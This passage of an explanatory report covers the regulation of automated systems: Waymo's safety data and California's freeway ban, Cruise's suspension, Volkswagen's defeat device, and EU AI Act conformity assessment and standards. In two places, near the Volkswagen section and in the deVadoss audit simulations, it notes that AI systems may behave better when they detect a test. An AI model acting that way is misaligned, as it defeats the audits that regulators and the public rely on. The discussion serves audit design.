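Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in the calculation, but it does not complete the proof, because Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by early 2025. In both crashes, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car or the traffic around it, but the American benchmark counts all deaths, regardless of fault.

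The calculation also assumes that the system and how people use it stay the same, as the software engineer Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and expanded to new cities. A mile that an older version drove in Phoenix is weaker evidence about the current version in Miami, particularly if an update introduced a new fault.

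Injuries are common enough for the sample to be informative. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In its published method, Waymo counts every crash with a reported injury, regardless of fault, and divides by its driverless miles. It estimates the human rate from police crash records and traffic data for the same areas, giving more weight to places where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human rate upwards because people do not report every crash to the police.

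Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large difference over so many miles, but a poor comparison could exaggerate it. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about 25% of injuries go unreported. Removing a correction of that size from the human crash rate would lower Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to 76%. Even if Waymo's estimate of the human rate were twice the true figure, its cars would have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The size of the benefit is therefore less certain than its existence, at least on the roads where Waymo has driven most.

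Outsiders have checked parts of this work. The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published an earlier version in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, though Waymo staff wrote it. A study that Waymo employees co-wrote with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Researchers can compare the crash data Waymo publishes with the reports it files with NHTSA, but a fully independent analysis would also need detailed records of where and when the cars drove.

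Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its miles come from ordinary streets. An average over all those miles can look excellent even if the cars have a serious weakness in one uncommon situation.

### How California suspended Cruise

California first used its permit powers against a major robotaxi service in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

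The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the car pulled over, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5m because its early crash reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

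As with the grounding of the 737 MAX, the power to suspend a permit let the DMV act quickly, within about three weeks. But the DMV had not found the fault before it gave Cruise permission to operate, and it depended on the company for much of the evidence. A European approval might not have caught the fault either. Under the Commission's 2022 rules, a car involved in an accident must aim to stop and then reach a safe position, which is roughly what Cruise's software attempted. To catch the fault, an assessor would have had to think of testing what happens when a person is trapped under the car.

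### Waymo's freeway ban and recalls

In November 2026, the DMV used a narrower remedy against Waymo, banning its driverless cars from California freeways but letting them continue on other streets. The restriction took effect on 11 November and covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries.

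Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Safety problems had now made the company halt freeway rides in California twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

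In this case, review after release worked before anyone was hurt. The regulator could act on near misses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. It also restricted the risky activity without shutting down the whole service. But road workers had faced the hazard more than once, and the first fixes had not removed it.

European rules explicitly cover both of these hazards, since an approved system must respond to road works and to police officers. An authority could still have missed the problem. Suppose a car mishandles one construction closure in 500. An assessor who stages 50 closures has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure and, by the formula for deaths, would need to stage about 1,500 for a 95% chance. A fleet that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week can reveal such a fault quickly, but it does so by testing on people who never agreed to take part.

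Recalls have a similar record. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to stop them illegally passing school buses that had their stop signs out. Austin's school district had reported a series of violations, some after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix. Companies can send a software fix to a fleet quickly, but engineers first have to find one that works without making the cars worse at something else.

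### Volkswagen's defeat device

Approval before sale has a different weakness, because a maker that knows the test can design a product to pass it. Until 2017, European authorities measured the emissions of new diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise these conditions. In the American models, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive.

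During a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. New models need approval from the EPA before sale, though not from NHTSA, so Volkswagen had deceived approval authorities in both the US and Europe.

A team at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars for a software update, but California's air regulator found that they still polluted too much.

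Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its new diesel models until it explained the results. Their power to withhold approval had not prevented the fraud, but it helped to end it. The affair has cost the company more than €30bn in penalties, compensation and repairs.

The EU responded by adding tests on public roads, which became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. Under a law that took effect in 2020, the Commission can also test cars already on sale, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. A road test is harder to recognise than a fixed laboratory routine, and checks on cars in use give makers less reason to expect that cheating will go undetected.

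An automated driving system could behave better on a test track than in traffic, even if nobody intended it to, much as some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. The European Commission lets authorities test any of its requirements themselves and obliges makers to report data from the road. Both measures could reveal a system that performs worse in use than it did when approved. However, the maker collects most of the road data and can leave out the part that matters, as Cruise did. Outsiders can supply some of the missing information, as when another driver filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the police on Highway 280.

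## How the EU AI Act's conformity assessment works

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the provider does the conformity assessment itself for most of the listed high-risk uses. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act rarely requires the kind of official approval that car makers need. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the rules in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

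### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on lifts, toys, gas appliances, medical devices and other goods. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Software that shuts off a gas boiler when it detects a faulty flame would qualify.

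In 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A program that learns when a family showers and heats the water in time would therefore normally fall outside the rules.

Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if the provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The intended purpose matters more than the technology, so a language model that is not high-risk when sold to summarise meetings becomes high-risk when sold to rank job applicants.

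Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task like converting CVs into a common format. Systems that profile people, including software that scores applicants, cannot use this exemption. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, documents its assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Since July 2026, providers no longer have to summarise their reasons in the database, so outsiders will find it harder to spot those that have wrongly exempted themselves. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

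### What the provider must build and document

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The last column shows what they might mean for a tool that screens CVs.

| Article | Requirement | Possible application to a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Test whether the tool marks down people who took parental leave |
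| 10. Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Check that past applications include enough older candidates |
| 11. Technical documentation | Show before sale how the system complies, and keep the file up to date | Describe the model, its data, its tests and planned updates |
| 12. Logging | Record events automatically | Record which version ranked which application |
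| 13. Information for deployers | Explain what the system can do and where it fails | Warn employers about jobs for which nobody has tested the tool |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let a recruiter see and reverse a rejection |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Make sure that hidden text in a CV cannot raise its rank |

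None of these articles sets a score that a system must reach. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds before testing the system against them, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A harmonised standard could supply some of the thresholds. Without one, the provider of the CV tool decides how large a gap between men's and women's success rates is acceptable.

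Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which documents how it designs and tests its systems, manages data, controls changes, monitors products after sale and reports incidents, and who is responsible for each task. The effort should be proportionate to the company's size, and small firms can meet some requirements in a simplified way.

The technical documentation describes the system's intended purpose, components, development and risk management, its performance metrics and the reasons for choosing them, and changes made over its life. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking (which can be digital for software) and keeps the documents for ten years. It must also register most Annex III systems in the EU database before sale. The public can read these entries, except those for police, migration and border systems. Systems for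 critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

After a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still complies. Much of this data has to come from deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026. As amended, it requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by September 2027.

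Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count. But the provider may never find out about it, because employers can report only on the people they hired, and nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

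### A CV-screening tool under internal control

Under Article 43, the provider always carries out the assessment for Annex III systems outside biometrics. The European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) sets out three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements in the table. It then verifies that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

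No outsider reads the file unless an authority asks for it, as with the toy duck under module A. When no harmonised standard exists, as can happen with a novel mechanism, a toy maker must get an outside check. The provider of a CV tool may still do the assessment alone, even though the tool decides whose job application a recruiter reads.

The legislators explained in the Act's introduction that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience was in product safety and these systems posed different kinds of risk. This caution is reasonable, because a certifier without the right expertise might add cost and false confidence. *Article 43*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's annotated copy, lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, but the Commission must first consider how well internal control works and whether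 notified bodies have enough capacity.

### A face-recognition system and its notified body

Biometric systems, such as software that picks out people on a watchlist as a crowd enters a stadium in a country that allows this, have a rule similar to the one for toys. If the provider fully applies harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider follows only some of them, it must go to a notified body under Annex VII. The standards are still unfinished, so a provider that wanted an assessment today would have to use a notified body.

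The notified body assesses the quality management system first and then the technical documentation. It can access the training and test data where the assessment requires it. If the provider's evidence is not convincing, the notified body can demand more tests, and if those do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only as a last resort. If it rejects the system because of poor training data, it must explain what was wrong, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

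After approval, the notified body audits the quality system periodically and can test the software again. The provider must tell it about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The certificate lasts at most four years, and renewing it requires a new assessment. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities.

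Providers normally choose their own notified body. But if the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the authority that supervises them acts as the notified body, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*.

The European Union added another exception in 2026 for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns a notified body and can withdraw the assignment if that body does the job badly. The provider still pays the fee, but the notified body has to satisfy the Commission to keep the work. This removes part of the conflict of interest in the PIP case, though only for a small group of products.

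### A safety component in a machine

The EU's machinery law sets the conformity assessment procedure for a factory press with a camera and a trained model that stops the press when a worker's hand comes too close. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that the maker trains once and never updates.

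If the rule applies, the maker can choose among three procedures. A notified body can examine the design while the maker controls production (modules B and C), check each machine (module G), or audit the full quality system (module H).

Article 43(3) of the AI Act would have added the AI requirements to whichever procedure the maker chose. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, so the article no longer applies to the press. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the duties on quality management, monitoring and incident reports.

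Article 43(3) still governs the boiler, so its maker follows the procedure in the gas appliance law. A notified body examines a representative boiler, and the maker then chooses one of four ways to have its production checked. As amended, Article 43(3) also requires the notified body to assess the AI software against Articles 8 to 15, assess the quality management system, and continue auditing that system after sale. To assess the software, the notified body has most of the same powers over data, tests and models as in the face-recognition case.

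| System | Who assesses it before sale | Who audits the quality system later |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | The provider | No outsider on a regular basis |
| Face recognition, without full use of standards | A notified body, or a supervisory authority for police and immigration use | The same body |
| Gas boiler with an AI safety component | A notified body, under gas appliance law and Article 43(3) | A notified body |
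| Factory press with a learning safety component | A notified body, under machinery law | Depends on the module and on rules the Commission has yet to write |

### Which gaps the 2026 amendment closed

Jacobs and colleagues compared every procedure available under the product laws in Annex I with Annex VII. Many of the procedures differ from it fundamentally, because legislators chose them without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets assessors, so their support for outside assessment is unsurprising, but anyone can check their comparison against the legal texts.

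They mainly argue that an assessor can learn little from a single inspection of a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody fully understands. Its performance may decline, or it may become more biased as its own outputs influence the data it learns from. They conclude that assessors must also examine how the provider deals with unexpected behaviour and return to check whether the provider follows its own procedures.

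Under the original Article 43(3), a notified body had to examine the technical documentation of an AI system in a gas boiler, but nobody had to audit the quality management system unless the gas appliance law required it. The Commission proposed adding that audit but deleting the rules on examining the documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, where a product law allowed a maker to rely on module H, auditors could then approve the organisation without examining the AI system. The final text requires both the audit and the examination, and adds the regular surveillance that the researchers had asked for.

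Some product laws require a notified body only if the maker does not apply harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) treats products under these laws as high-risk even when their makers apply those standards, but lets the makers avoid a notified body if they also apply standards that cover all the AI requirements. This supports Jacobs and colleagues, who argued against a literal reading of Article 6(1) under which applying harmonised standards might exempt a product from high-risk status and all of the AI requirements.

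Three of their criticisms remain. Internal control still involves no continuing surveillance by an outsider. The provider of a CV tool has to monitor it, and authorities can investigate, but nobody has a duty to visit and check that the provider is still monitoring. Moving machinery out of Article 43(3) may also have created a new version of the old gap. If the maker of the press chooses modules B and C, the machinery law does not provide for regular audits of the maker's quality system, and the Commission's instructions do not clearly require it to add them.

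The second problem is that a product's status depends on how dangerous legislators thought it was before anyone put AI into it. For example, the maker of a small boat for sheltered waters can assess its design without a third party. An AI safety component in that boat therefore does not count as high-risk under the Act, even if it makes the boat more dangerous. The amendment did not change this rule.

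Custom-made medical devices are the most striking exception, because the medical device law generally requires a notified body for dangerous devices but not for custom-made ones, apart from the riskiest implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis where a mistake could kill the patient. Because no third party has to assess it, none of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. They call for an urgent correction. The gap may be small in practice, since a custom-made device must be built to a written prescription for a particular patient, which excludes software sold to hospitals for general use. But it could grow if AI makes software for individual patients cheap to produce.

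### When an update creates a new system

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The legislators gave a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

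A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in its technical documentation, much as a device maker does in an FDA change plan. Suppose the company behind the CV tool plans to retrain it every three months and release a new version only if the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women differ by no more than three percentage points. Releasing a version with a five-point gap would fall outside the plan and probably require a new assessment. Selling the tool to predict which employees will resign would certainly require one, because that is a new intended purpose.

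In Europe, a notified body would take the FDA's place in reviewing the face-recognition system's plan, but the provider of the CV tool writes and approves its own plan and decides whether each update complies with it. The provider has the same reason to regard a change as small that Boeing had with MCAS.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a harder case. A hospital uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease then brings in many more older patients than the software's developers had expected. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new data. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age and introduces a new way of explaining decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the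 provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

Under the Act, whether the system needs a new assessment depends on whether the provider had planned these changes and whether they affect compliance. A system can remain accurate and still stop complying, because the requirements also cover fairness, transparency and human oversight. If the hospital's engineers made the changes, the hospital might have to arrange the new assessment, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. Since the 2026 amendment, the original company must generally help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses and by giving technical access.

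Ferrario suggests a stricter test taken from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same if it keeps the same function, has to meet the same list of commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meets them to the same degree. By this test, the hospital's software has probably become a new system, because the provider added commitments to the original list. One advantage of the test is that the provider must state in advance what it will measure. Taken literally, though, the test would also count a system as new after every measurable improvement, so a regulator would have to decide how much variation to allow.

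The Act gives even less guidance on whether two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. In another of Ferrario's examples, a company offers two airports face-recognition systems that use the same models but run at different speeds. If one starts to misidentify people, an authority has to decide whether the other has the same fault and needs the same remedy. A car's type number helps answer this question, but software that a provider adjusts for each customer may have no obvious equivalent.

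Under a 2026 European Union rule, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the high-risk rules apply may keep selling units of the "same type and model" without an assessment, as long as the design stays unchanged. This gives providers a reason to describe new software as another copy of an old product.

### A trial of self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed their own AI system to find out what self-certification reveals. The system reads facial expressions for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's emotions. Because the harmonised standards were not ready, the researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

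They had assessed an earlier version mostly from its documentation. When they rebuilt the model and tested it, it chose the correct emotion out of four about 54% of the time, but its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. A model with no information would assign 25% to each emotion. The published accuracy figures had not shown this weakness.

Annex VI requires the provider to examine its documentation but not to repeat its tests. Article 9 requires testing, but the provider chooses what to measure. A provider that has measured only accuracy could therefore find its file complete and miss a problem that accuracy does not reveal.

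The researchers then collected more varied images, labelled them by sex, race and age, and trained a much larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the new version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They did not assess the catalogue's other four areas, which are transparency, data protection, human control, and safety and security.

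An outside assessor might have been less satisfied. The model was right for nearly 70% of the faces labelled Caucasian but only 62% of those labelled African-American, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was right 46% of the time. The researchers left this unresolved because they could not find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. The model's new confidence level of 79% may also be a fault, since it exceeds the model's accuracy of 68%.

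The trial had no legal force, but it improved the system, which is good evidence that a structured self-check is worth doing. Emotion recognition falls into the biometric category, so a provider cannot use internal control until it can apply harmonised standards in full. But the provider of a CV tool could lawfully make similar judgments about which gaps are acceptable, and about groups outside its main market, without anyone reviewing them.

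### Certificates with an error rate and an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, criticises the Act for treating conformity as a fixed property. Nothing in it specifies how often a system may fail, how confident the assessor must be or how long the result holds. The last point is only partly right, because certificates from notified bodies expire after four years at most for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. But a provider's own declaration under internal control has no expiry date.

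deVadoss would replace the pass with a claim that a system fails in less than, say, 5% of cases, with 97.5% confidence, until a given date. In one example, an auditor tests 400 cases and the system passes if it fails in no more than 11 of them. If its true failure rate is 5%, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. This strictness has a cost, because a system that fails in only 2% of cases would still be turned down about one time in nine.

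The claim covers one version in a stated mix of situations. Limiting it to one version would answer Ferrario's question by making every change a substantial modification, but a provider that updates its software weekly would need a new audit each week. Repeated audits also give bad systems more chances to pass by luck. In a simulation of 24 consecutive audits, some of them of systems right at the failure limit, at least one of those systems passed in 23% of runs.

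Another simulation models software that detects when it is being tested and behaves better, as Volkswagen's did. The system fails in 6% of real cases, but 60% less often when it detects a test. It passes the audit 74% of the time if it always detects it, but 0.2% of the time if the auditor secretly selects cases from real use and judges them afterwards. All of deVadoss's figures come from simulations, and the method needs an independent auditor with access to real cases.

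A system can also have a low average error rate but treat one group badly. Suppose a CV tool misjudges 2% of applicants in general, but 15% of a group that makes up one applicant in a hundred. By deVadoss's figures, it would pass an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. To have a good chance of showing that the tool works for this group, an auditor needs 312 cases from it, or about 31,200 applications if the auditor takes them as they come. Selecting applicants from the group would take far less work, if the auditor knows which group to look for and may legally record who belongs to it.

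Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate, because this decides how much risk society should bear. The authority would also define the conditions in which the system has to work, such as glare or a scratched lens for a car's camera. A tester then varies the inputs at random within these conditions, records how close the system comes to a wrong answer, and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. The tester does not need to see inside the model and can repeat the test after each update.

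Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's limit for critical functions, one failure in a billion hours. They do not test a real product, and their own formula suggests how hard it would be to do so. To keep the margin of error below *t*, with a probability *α* that the result is wrong, a tester needs at least this many samples:

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

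A margin of one percentage point with 99% confidence requires about 23,000 samples, which is practical for software. A margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 billion billion. The method also assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that its formal guarantee fails if the scores don't. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, unfairness or conditions outside the defined range.

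These certificates would therefore suit the face-recognition system better than the CV tool. A tester can show the face-recognition software photographs of known people and count the wrong matches. To count the CV tool's mistakes, someone must first decide which applicants deserved an interview, and experienced recruiters may disagree. An auditor can still measure how often changing only the name on a CV changes the tool's result, and an authority could set a limit for that.

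## Standards, assessors and the delay of the EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU's legislators expected that harmonised standards would exist by then and that notified bodies would be ready for the systems that need an outside check. Both were late, so the EU postponed the rules through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

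### The new timetable

For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally scheduled. For AI in regulated products, such as boilers and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI |
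| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the second deadline; the Act's rules on notified bodies begin to apply |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission publishes the first reference to a standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the listed uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Last day for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the Act |
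| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, lists both missed deadlines. The legislators explained that starting the rules on time without standards, guidance or national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive.

This argument is stronger for some systems than others. A face-recognition provider needs a notified body until the standards are complete, so if none were available, it could not legally sell its system. The provider of a CV-screening tool does its own assessment and could have complied in August 2026. But it would have had to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed with its answer.

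In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the present dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know the start dates, but the rules will take effect even if the standards are late again.

### Finding enough assessors

A certifier that applies to become a notified body for AI must specify what it wants to assess, using codes listed in the 2026 regulation. Some codes refer to product laws and others to the three kinds of biometric system. Others refer to technologies, with separate codes for software that processes text, images or sound, for generative AI, and for emerging types such as AI agents. A body that assesses face recognition in a stadium would need the codes for both remote biometric identification and image processing.

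The codes should prevent a laboratory whose expertise is in boilers from using its old designation to assess a language model. But the EU adopted them almost a year after the Act's rules on notified bodies began to apply.

Certifiers that already work under a product law can start sooner. A notified body for gas appliances may assess a boiler's AI software without a new designation if the authority that designated it checked its independence and its expertise in the relevant kind of AI. Some bodies may not meet this condition, since an authority that designated a boiler laboratory ten years ago had little reason to check its expertise in machine learning. Bodies that use this interim power must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

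According to the regulation's introduction, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but makers of regulated products do not have to comply until August 2028. The power may therefore run out six months before most makers need it. The article sets only the deadline for applying, so a body could argue that it may continue while awaiting a decision. If many bodies apply near the deadline, national authorities will have about six months to assess them all. The medical device sector has already run short of assessors after a similar change.

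To save time, the EU lets an assessment body that works under several product laws apply once for all of them. No earlier product law covers biometric systems, so there is no interim power for them, and their assessors need a full designation before December 2027.

### How CEN and CENELEC write a standard

CEN handles standards in general, and CENELEC handles standards for electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The national bodies appoint experts to its working groups, who draft each standard by consensus. CEN and CENELEC then invite public comments, and the national bodies normally vote on the final text. The Commission checks the finished standard and decides whether to publish its reference in the Official Journal.

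Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, had completed this process by October 2026. It sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. The draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026), went out for comment on 30 October 2025. The national bodies approved the final version in June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.

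The Commission's reference to the quality management standard EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced it five days later. The standards for the AI systems themselves, on matters such as data, accuracy and cybersecurity, were still in development.

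EN 18286 therefore gives providers only limited help. It covers how the maker of a CV tool should organise its work, but not how accurate or fair the tool must be. Its legal effect is also uncertain, because the European Commission's request for standards described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Authorities will probably still treat compliance with EN 18286 as good evidence. But compliance does not exempt a face-recognition provider from using a notified body, because that exemption requires standards for the system itself.

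CEN and CENELEC could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, because the European Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17. Its overall aim and its concept of risk differed from the Act's. ISO standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they also found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

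In autumn 2025 the technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work made two decisions to support the committee, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It postponed proposals for new projects. It also let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the final vote on a standard that had done well at the comment stage. These shortcuts save months but give consumer groups and small companies fewer chances to change the text.

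### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders cannot easily find out who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Their code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation when repeating what they heard in meetings.

The available counts of JTC 21's membership conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of members came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. The European Commission cites a questionnaire launched two months later, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The questionnaire covers only those who answered, and some of the experts counted as independent may have business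 clients.

Neither count measures influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, with average grants of €366,000 to €1.65m a year, which must cover their standards work in every field. They still have some influence, as the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups and Small Business Standards leads the one that wrote EN 18286.

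### Private standards and fundamental rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards committees. These committees know product safety well but have little experience with fundamental rights, and Parliament has no veto over what they write.

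If a standard covering the hiring tool sets a maximum gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, a private committee helps decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. If the standard only requires providers to choose a measure and document their reasons, each provider makes that decision alone. In its checklist for reviewing standards, the Commission favours precision, asking for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that other people can repeat.

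In 2016 the EU Court ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings had cracked because of defective stone beneath the building. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court whether it could interpret the European standard for the stone.

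In 2024 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, won a case over four harmonised standards (three of them toy safety standards from the EN 71 series) that the Commission had refused to give them. The Court found an overriding public interest in letting people read standards that have legal effects. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, so anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from it. DIN (2026) sells the German edition from €149.80.

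Access to drafts and minutes is still in dispute. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the Commission's role, the European Commission (2025) said of the standards bodies that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group wanted the standards bodies to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

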